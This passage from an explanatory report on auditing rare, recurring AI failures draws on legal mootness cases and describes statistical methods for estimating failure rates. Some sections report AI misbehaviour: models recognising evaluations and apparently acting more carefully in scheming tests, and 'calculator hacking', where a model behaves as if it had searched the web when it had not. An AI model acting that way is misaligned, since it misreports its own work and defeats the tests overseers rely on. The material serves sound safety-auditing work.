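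The average stay was eleven days. One of the mothers left eight days after she joined the suit, and all of them had gone long before an appeals court considered the case in 2023. That court found no evidence that any of them was likely to return, but applied the public-interest exception and held the rule invalid. In *Texas Department of Family and Protective Services v. Grassroots Leadership, Inc.*, the Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision and dismissed the case.

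Eleven days was too short for a lawsuit, so the argument was about recurrence. For the case to continue, a mother had to show that officials were likely to detain her again at one of the two centres, with a minor child, and for longer than the consent decree allowed. Dilley held about 16,000 people in 2015 alone, but the mothers' own expert knew of just over twenty families, in her whole career, whom the government had detained again at either centre. The mothers' position was much like that of the chatbot's users. New families kept arriving under the same rule while the centres operated, but any one mother would probably never be detained there again.

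Justice Evan Young's opinion explains why the Texas Supreme Court cared who would face the issue next. In his view, the ordinary exception for recurring disputes is not really an exception, because two sides who will probably meet again over the same issue still have a dispute that a court can settle. A ruling on an issue that only other people will face does nothing for anyone in the case and amounts to an advisory opinion. The Texas constitution gives the job of advising state officials to the attorney general. Young also quoted an earlier warning that courts able to hear any moot case of public concern would have "unbridled power to decide any question" they thought important.

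The mothers remained free to sue if the government detained them again, and Young left open whether a class action would have survived. But nearly ten years after the suit began, no court's ruling on the legality of the rule was still in force. This is a good argument for the exception, because a rule that affects each family for eleven days can govern thousands of families without ever facing a final judgment, unless someone can organise and pay for a class action. Young noted that this case was not a class action, apparently for funding reasons.

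The exception also spares judges from predicting what will happen to a plaintiff. In 2013 James Hall wanted to run as an independent in a special election for one of Alabama's seats in Congress, but he could not collect enough signatures in the short time allowed. A federal trial judge found the signature requirement unconstitutional for special elections. In 2018 an appeals court dismissed the case as moot, partly because it thought another special election in Hall's district was highly unlikely during his lifetime. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the requirement is fair to independent candidates, and the next independent to run in a special election would have just as little time to meet it.

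In his *Honig* dissent, Scalia acknowledged that *Roe v. Wade* and some election cases had dropped the same-party requirement and relied instead on the likelihood that the issue would arise again for other members of the public. He suggested that later decisions might have limited those cases to abortion and elections. Brennan thought the Court in *Roe* had assumed that Roe herself might again have an unwanted pregnancy and want an abortion. On either reading, the Court heard a case whose practical importance was mostly for other women.

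### Why the state exception fits auditing better

The public-interest exception is the nearest legal counterpart to auditing across users. An auditor following the federal rule would ask whether the mother who received the dangerous dose is likely to receive another, while one following the exception would ask whether other parents are likely to receive one, which is what a developer or regulator needs to know. A class action also counts other people, but someone must first define the class, find a suitable representative and persuade a judge to certify it, which is hard when many of the parents do not know about the error. Since *TransUnion*, each class member who wants damages must also have suffered a concrete injury.

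Young's main objection to the exception does not apply to auditors either. He accepted that advisory opinions "can be quite valuable" and objected only to courts giving them without constitutional authority. Some states give their courts that authority, and since 1780 the Massachusetts constitution has required the state's highest judges to advise the governor and legislature on important legal questions. Auditors give advice as part of their ordinary work, and an audit report on last month's overdoses does not settle anyone's legal rights, so it needs no live dispute between the developer and a particular user.

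His worry about unlimited power is harder to dismiss, because with so many uses, recurrence is easy to show. At 10 million conversations a day, even a one-in-a-billion failure will recur about every hundred days. Almost any mistake a model has made once will eventually affect someone else if the model stays in use. A rule requiring an audit whenever a failure was likely to recur for anyone would therefore exclude almost nothing, the result the majority in *Murphy* feared.

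An auditor would have to rely mostly on the requirement of public importance to decide which failures to review. Importance should depend on the severity of the harm as well as its frequency. A fatal dose for a child in one answer out of a billion may deserve an investigation, while an unwanted goblin in one answer out of a hundred may not. State courts can judge importance case by case, but an auditor with thousands of candidates would need to set thresholds in advance. Otherwise, the auditor may review only the failures that someone at the company finds interesting.

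### When two failures count as the same

All these figures depend on what counts as the same failure. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007). In the summer of 2004, Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, was running broadcast advertisements that urged people to tell the state's two senators, one of whom was up for re-election, to oppose the blocking of judicial nominees. In the weeks before an election, federal law barred corporations, including this non-profit group, from paying for broadcasts that named a candidate. The group sued to keep running the advertisements, but the election ended long before the courts finished.

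The Federal Election Commission, which enforces that law, argued that the dispute would recur only if the group ran future advertisements with every characteristic the trial court had considered legally relevant. Roberts thought this demanded too much. Advertisements and elections never match in every detail, so hardly anyone who objected to how a law applied to particular facts could use the exception. He found it enough that the group credibly planned "materially similar" advertisements and that the Commission would probably enforce the law against them too.

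*Honig* suggests that two events can be materially similar when a common policy lies behind them. Brennan counted exclusion by any school district in California as a repetition, even though only San Francisco had excluded Smith, because the state superintendent claimed the same power for every district. He contrasted this with *Los Angeles v. Lyons*, in which a man whom the police had choked could not show that the city authorised officers to treat people that way.

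In an AI system, the closest equivalent of a common policy is a common cause. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so an auditor who looked for identical text would miss most repetitions. After the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, praise for a bad idea and encouragement to stop taking medication had very different consequences but the same cause, and restoring the previous version addressed both. The same harm can also have different causes. Two parents might receive the same tenfold overdose because the model misplaced a decimal point for one and confused infant drops with a weaker syrup for the other. Fixing the decimal error could leave the confusion between products uncorrected.

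Brennan could establish the common policy from the superintendent's arguments, but an auditor usually learns the cause of a failure only by investigating it. The auditor therefore cannot require proof of a common cause before deciding whether to investigate. Instead, the auditor can start with a provisional group based on the situation and the harm, such as "overdoses of this painkiller for children", and revise it as evidence about causes comes in. Two failures belong together if a single change to the system removes both. The auditor can test this by asking the system the questions that led to both failures many times, with and without the change.

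The provisional group should be neither too narrow nor too broad. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 dangerous doses a day, spread evenly over ten medicines, five age groups and four languages. An auditor who required the same medicine, age group and language would have 200 separate failures, each occurring once every two days, and might dismiss them all as isolated. A group as broad as "wrong medical figures" would certainly recur, but it would mix so many causes that its failure rate would be little help in deciding what to repair. Starting with all 100 dangerous doses seems a reasonable compromise. If the auditor then finds that misplaced decimal points cause 95 of them and confusion over the strength of the medicine causes the other five, these become two failures with separate rates, and fixing the decimal points still leaves five dangerous doses a day.

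## Estimating how often a rare AI failure will recur

The Justices in *Honig v. Doe* argued over what a "reasonable expectation" of recurrence means but gave no figure. An auditor can estimate the chance that a failure in a widely used AI system will recur, because the system's number of future uses is large and roughly predictable. If a failure occurs in a share p of uses and the system will handle N more, the expected number of repeats is N × p, and the chance of at least one repeat is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

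On a large service almost any failure will eventually recur, so the expected number of recurrences is more useful than the chance of at least one. Three dangerous doses a month call for a different response than 3,000 do. To tell such cases apart, the auditor needs to know p to within perhaps a factor of ten, which is hard when p is very small.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer asks its chatbot 1,000 questions about children's medicines, and none of the answers gives a dangerous dose. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing is (1 − p)^1,000. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chatbot would pass 37% of the time. At one in 100,000, it would pass 99% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence against a rate that low.

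The rule of three turns this into a bound. Set the chance of a clean result at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. A service that has 10,000 conversations a day about children's medicines could pass this test and still give 30 dangerous doses daily. To rule out rates above one in a million, the developer would need three million clean tests.

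Measuring a failure rate takes even more model runs than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a one-in-100,000 failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate requires about 10 million runs.

A single failure also leaves the rate very uncertain. If the developer finds exactly one dangerous dose in 1,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, a more than two-hundredfold range. A user's complaint is even harder to interpret because it doesn't include a count of the uses in which nothing went wrong.

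### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was good or bad. A model may answer two questions well in the test even though it would answer one badly once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in probability to forecast failures that a test set is too small to contain.

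The estimate starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a model produces a given behaviour when it answers one fixed query once. An auditor can estimate this by asking the same query many times and recording the fraction of answers that show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the auditor can find the probability with less computation by multiplying together the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that sentence.

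Jones and colleagues then look at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. In a test set of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability roughly estimates Q(100), and the highest roughly estimates Q(1,000). If users later send 100,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability among them will probably be near Q(100,000), which is higher than any in the test set.

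To reach it, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that extreme values tend towards under fairly general conditions. The share of queries that score above ψ, written S(ψ), then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

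log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set. At the score they are looking for, the share is 1/n, so the line gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability (p) of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. All 1,000 queries would almost certainly receive good answers. Looking at ten times as many queries reduces −log₁₀ p by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase reduces it by a third again, to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore produce the failure about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

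For an audit, the most useful result is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the failure when the model answers each of them once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If every query had the same probability p of eliciting the failure, the aggregate risk over n queries would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. Jones and colleagues instead estimated it by simulation, drawing ordinary queries from the test data and the riskiest ones from the fitted line. They found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to cause the failure.

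In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to obtain instructions for making it. The researchers used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their underlying base models. The Gumbel forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a log-normal curve to the whole test set, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This difference matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

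Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. An auditor using the method would usually get within a factor of ten, but would have no warning when an estimate was far off. Forecasts of aggregate risk were somewhat more accurate. With 1,000 test queries, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

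Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, so they missed harmful answers that were worded differently. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. 75% of their forecasts were right about whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer.

The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and people put new models to new uses. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small beta tests. An auditor investigating the painkiller error would therefore want parents' real questions, with their misspellings and missing details, because tidy questions written by staff could have quite different elicitation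 probabilities. The experiments also extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones covers six.

### Measuring very small probabilities

If a query has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, an auditor would have to run it about three million times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the number of runs needed. Most rely on importance sampling, which means making the failure artificially common, counting it, and correcting for the change.

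In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a less safe copy of a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. They sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. As a simplified example, suppose the copy gives a particular harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000, so their weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000, although 500 samples from that model would probably have contained no harmful answers.

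Their results also show that one good answer is weak evidence that a model won't respond harmfully to the same request another time. They put 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Similarly, the second, correct answer the mother received about the painkiller was weak evidence that the first was a fluke.

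Small changes in wording can affect how often a failure appears more than chance does. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability went from about one in eight million to 28%. An auditor who re-asks only the exact question in a complaint could get a figure thousands of times too high or too low for other users. It is probably better to collect many versions of the question and estimate the probability for each.

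Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and retrain the copy until it produces the rare event often. They need a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, but no existing example of it. After training the copy, they used 128 samples per estimate to measure the probability of events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In 95% of repeated runs, the estimate was within about a factor of 16 of the true probability.

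Auditors can also redirect sampling effort toward unusual answers without changing the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause many answers at intervals as the model writes them and sort them into groups. They copy answers from unusual groups, drop some from crowded ones, and adjust each answer's statistical weight so that the final estimate stays unbiased. In their main comparison, the method was at best only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a poor choice of groups made it less efficient than plain sampling. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the probability being estimated.

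Liu and colleagues' method has an advantage when the auditor changes the definition of the failure. They first estimated how often a small model wrote a very toxic story, then lowered the threshold to include milder stories. When they reused their old samples, most versions of their method estimated the new rate to within about 2%. Two methods that steer sampling towards the original target, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low because their samples contained too few of the milder stories. An auditor who starts with a provisional group of failures and widens it as evidence comes in would face this problem.

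The methods above hold the query fixed. Kim and colleagues instead varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that a few values caused most of the errors. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction was 2/7. After a first round of tests finds such values, an auditor can test them more often and correct the estimated failure rate for the extra tests. This approach would suit questions about doses, since an auditor could vary the child's weight, the medicine and its strength, and check each answer against a dosing table. The auditor would need to count each wrong answer, however, because a parent may ask only once. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when most of several answers to the same problem were wrong, which excludes occasional errors.

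Outside auditors usually cannot see inside a commercial model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives extreme answers, using only the answers themselves. They generate artificial prompts from random numbers, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, and vary them to find worse ones, recording the probability of each step. With GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, they estimated that 1.3% of randomly generated prompts led to an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They warn that their estimates are not rates for real use, and changing the model that generated the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

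| Method | Probability it estimates | Saving over plain sampling | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to one fixed query | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Needs the model's weights; single-turn tests on small open models |
| Yang and colleagues | A rare event in the output for one fixed prompt, down to one in a billion | Over 800 times on average for the simplest events, at rates below one in 10 million | Needs the weights; largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters |
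| Liu and colleagues | An answer above a severity threshold, for one fixed prompt | About twofold at best in the main comparison | Needs access to the model's internal activations |
| Kim and colleagues | A wrong majority answer across versions of one problem | Up to 156 times fewer runs, often far less | Needs fill-in-the-blank questions with known answers |
| Eshra and colleagues | A runaway or repetitive answer across artificial prompts | No single ratio; 200 to 3,700 queries per estimate | Needs a graded measure of severity; prompts do not resemble real use |

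None of these methods has yet measured a failure like the painkiller overdose at one in a million on a leading commercial model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics to the same problem, but when Yang and colleagues tested its sampling procedure on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) collected a billion answers from one small model to establish what its rare behaviours looked like, and compared ways of generating more examples. No method both used little compute and produced examples that were faithful to the real ones. Importance sampling is also affected, because if the altered copy produces only some forms of a failure, most runs will underestimate how common the failure is.

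The best method also depends on whether overestimating or underestimating would be worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. The paper's own method often did best when the scoring penalised errors in both directions about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily. For a possibly fatal dose, an auditor should prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, and accept some unnecessary investigations.

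### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI reuses questions that people have already asked instead of inventing realistic ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues choose user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. An unreleased model then writes the next answer. A second model checks the answers for each type of misbehaviour, and the share of answers it flags for a type is the forecast for that type. After the release, the researchers apply the same grading to real traffic to check the forecast's accuracy.

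The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, but after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, reports that forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 alone give the same median. Of those 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two and the other five were too low. For example, the forecast for encouraging users to depend emotionally on the model was 10.6 per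 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 32.1. Five cases are too few to prove a bias, but an auditor should not assume that the large errors will cancel out.

The worst forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. But for GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast that repeated GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been more accurate.

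On average, the researchers found no evidence that the simulation was better than that simple assumption (p = 0.66), although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. While checking their data, they had also corrected a GPT-5.2 rate entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that had made the simulation look more accurate. The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before a release. Of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer for eight.

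Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the software that ran the model and the tools it could use. Even when they reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, some rates differed from the real ones. An auditor who replayed old conversations on a withdrawn model would face the same problem.

### When the failure is too rare to replay

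OpenAI says that its experiments cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A new type of misbehaviour, which nobody has thought to look for, must be more common than that to be detected. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice one only if it appeared at least ten times, and with about 700,000 conversations that sets the threshold at roughly one in 35,000. A painkiller error that occurs once in a million conversations would have about a 50% chance of not appearing in those 700,000.

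Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about children's medicines and all the overdoses occur in that group. If the overall rate is one overdose per million conversations, the rate within the group is one in 1,000. By the rule of three, an auditor who replays 3,000 conversations from the group has a 95% chance of seeing at least one overdose, and dividing the group's rate by 1,000 gives the rate for the whole service. It is hard to know which group to sample, but a single complaint can suggest one. If many overdoses occur outside that group, the estimate will be too low.

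Grading errors also become more serious as failures become rarer. If an auditor replays a million conversations that contain one real overdose, and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, about 100 of the 101 flagged answers will be false alarms. Someone, ideally a pharmacist, then has to read all 101. A failure the grader misses is harder to deal with, because nobody will know to read it.

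Outside auditors also can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, using 100,000 conversations for each model. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Estimates that accurate are useful for common misbehaviour. But an auditor who found no instance of a rare failure in 100,000 conversations could conclude only that its rate was probably below three in 100,000, even if people still used chatbots as they did in 2023.

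### Published rates from real traffic

The same paper gives some of the few published failure rates for real use. The rates below are per 100,000 answers in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and cover the reasoning versions of each model.

| Type of answer | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
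| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The GPT-5.4 figures come from about 700,000 conversations over two weeks in March 2026, so a self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means about 26 flagged answers. Chance alone could plausibly produce anything from 17 to 38 at the same underlying rate, so the apparent improvement from GPT-5.2 may not be real. Williams and colleagues list samples of about 200,000 conversations for each earlier model, but their GPT-5 rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for extremist content would need a larger sample.

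Even so, at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a service that gave 10 million answers a day would give 370 unsafe ones. Most of them would presumably go to people who mention suicide or self-harm.

Hateful content more than halved between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then returned to its earlier level in GPT-5.4. An auditor who closed the investigation when GPT-5.1 left service would have been wrong within a few months.

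These rates exclude OpenAI's traffic from business customers and other companies' software, as well as temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. People who discuss their most sensitive problems may well be more likely to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, in which case the true rates for some harms could be higher.

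### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is less safe to assume now that models can often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each was a test. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seemed to judge largely by format, such as exam-style questions.

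A model that can identify a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, so the researchers also examined the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers. The model mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of cases in evaluations designed to provoke scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. The researchers also judged that this awareness affected its decisions far more often in the scheming evaluations. These figures could miss cases, since a model may act on a suspicion without writing it down.

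If a model is more careful whenever it detects a test, applying the rule of three to 1,000 clean tests bounds its failure rate only in tests. The result can be nearly worthless for estimating how often the model fails in use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues would extend the same error. Their method estimates elicitation probabilities from test queries and extrapolates the trend, so if the model behaves more cautiously during the test, the whole fitted line could be too low. Importance sampling has a similar weakness, because it estimates the original model's behaviour on whatever prompt the auditor supplies. If that prompt looks like a test, even a perfect estimate describes behaviour under test. The maths problems of Kim and colleagues look like exam questions, but a model that miscalculates 2/7 of 84 is probably not doing so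 on purpose and would be unlikely to do better in real use.

Estimates from artificial prompts may also not apply to users, because a safety filter may block most test prompts but very few real ones, or the reverse. When Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

Replayed conversations are the most convincing tests because they come from real users. They are harder to make convincing when a model acts through tools, for example by editing files or running code. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff. They showed a model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic imitation,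 it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also consult materials such as the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. An outside auditor would rarely have access to any of those materials.

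## Turning individual complaints into evidence of a pattern

An outside auditor who cannot replay a company's private conversations can still ask its users for complaints. Suppose 10% of the people who ask a chatbot about medicines write in Spanish, and 20 users across all languages complain about a wrong dose. If Spanish speakers were no more likely to complain than anyone else, about two of the 20 complaints would be theirs, and the chance of eight or more would be about one in 2,400. Eight complaints in Spanish would therefore be good evidence that something is different about the Spanish answers or the people who receive them, even if nobody had checked whether any single complaint was justified.

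Spanish speakers might just complain more readily. If they complained at twice the average rate, eight or more of the 20 complaints would come from them about 3% of the time. An auditor who checked all 20 languages after every new complaint would probably find a coincidence of that size before long, so a sound method has to allow for the number of checks.

### What aggregated individual reporting involves

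Aggregated individual reporting is a system that collects users' reports about one AI system, pools them, and acts on the patterns. Dai and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025 and revised the proposal in June 2026, define it by three parts:

1. People affected by one particular AI system report their own experiences with it.
2. An administrator pools the reports over time to find out how the system behaves.
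3. If the pooled reports show certain patterns, the administrator acts on them.

The administrator can be the developer, a client or an outside body. A developer can repair the system directly but can also ignore the reports, while an outside body has less information and must rely on publicity or legal pressure. In one example, a hospital group collects clinicians' notes on mistakes by software that writes up medical appointments. A clinician who corrects one wrong entry may then forget about it. If the pooled notes show that the software often makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the developer.

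Many complaint systems handle complaints individually but don't use them together as evidence of a pattern. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from these complaints taken together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. By contrast, the agencies that run the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) watch for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls this kind of reporting a critical first step towards using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation.

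Pooled evidence is also harder to dismiss. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect volunteers' data on YouTube's recommendations. It found that the recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare had more direct results. It pools drivers' data on what ride-hailing companies pay them, and its figures contributed to legislation.

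### Systems that handle one event at a time

The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections of AI failures, catalogues events that mostly come from news stories. By September 2026 its numbering had reached Incident 1697, in which a former Californian police officer reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing. The entry records a serious abuse by one person, but nobody could use it to work out how often the system makes mistakes.

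Repeated failures are hard to classify in such a catalogue. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal to record repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same system, the same causes and similar harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

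Counting cases instead of database entries can change a total enormously. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The search found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases must come from three entries that summarise many people's experiences.

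Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, also handle reports one at a time. When OpenAI opened one for safety problems in March 2026, it assigned two teams to review submissions and pass each to the team responsible for the issue, according to SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (2026). This works well for a flaw that an attacker can trigger at will, since a single demonstration proves it exists. A report of one overdose that nobody can reproduce is much less likely to lead to a reward or a fix.

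Flaw disclosure means telling a developer, and sometimes others, about a weakness so that they can fix it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. The paper's tool, also called FLARE-AI, turns one form into a standard report that a person can send to several organisations at once. By default it stores nothing, so if fifty parents used it to report the same overdose, only someone who received their reports could notice the match, though the standard format would make that easier.

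### A test that runs as reports arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, supply a statistical method for the pooling. They compare each group's share of users, u, with its share of reports, s. The auditor chooses a factor β and tests whether

s > β × u.

With β = 2, a group that makes up 10% of users must send more than 20% of the reports before the result counts against the system. β allows for some groups complaining more readily than others.

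Dai, Gradu and colleagues give three versions of the test, of which the most useful treats the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Each group starts with evidence of zero, and after every report the auditor updates it:

new evidence = old evidence + ln(1 + λ(x − βu)).

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The auditor flags the group once its evidence reaches ln(number of groups/α), where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly.

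In the Spanish example, let β = 2, α = 0.05 and λ = 1, and imagine a gambler who starts with $1. Each complaint in Spanish multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and each complaint in another language multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% of complaints are in Spanish, the game is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If the true share is lower, the gambler loses on average. Ville's inequality implies that in a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $400 is at most 1 in 400. With 20 languages, the chance of wrongly flagging any of them is therefore at most 20 in 400, or 5%. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 400, or ln(20/0.05) ≈ 5.99.

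The guarantee holds however long the game lasts, so the auditor can check the total after every report and stop as soon as it crosses the threshold. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each use carries a 5% risk of a false alarm and the overall risk climbs with every repetition.

Suppose now that Spanish speakers send 40% of the complaints. Each of theirs adds ln 1.8, or 0.588, and each of the others subtracts 0.223, so the evidence grows on average by

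0.4 × 0.588 − 0.6 × 0.223 ≈ 0.101

per report. At that pace it reaches 5.99 after about 59 reports, some 24 of them in Spanish. A bet of 1.25 would be ideal here, but the method caps bets at 1. In practice the auditor does not know the best bet in advance, so the full method starts at zero and adjusts λ after each report, which usually takes somewhat longer.

If people who ask in Spanish are as likely as other users to report a wrong dose when they get one, those 59 reports are good evidence that they get wrong doses more often, even if nobody has gotten one twice.

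Testing more groups delays the flag only slightly. With 200 groups instead of 20, it would come after about 82 reports. Requiring a bigger disparity by raising β from 2 to 3 would delay it much longer, until about 265 reports, even with the best fixed bet.

Problems that affect small groups are even harder to detect. A language with 1% of users and 4% of complaints has the same disparity as Spanish, but it takes about 756 reports to flag. If 100 people a day received a dangerous dose and one in 20 of them complained, the auditor would get five complaints a day. At that rate, the auditor would detect the problem in Spanish in 12 days and the one in the smaller language in five months. Five months is more than twice the roughly ten weeks between updates to GPT-4o, so a failure that affects a small group could still disappear before the auditor had enough complaints to detect it.

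### From reports to harm

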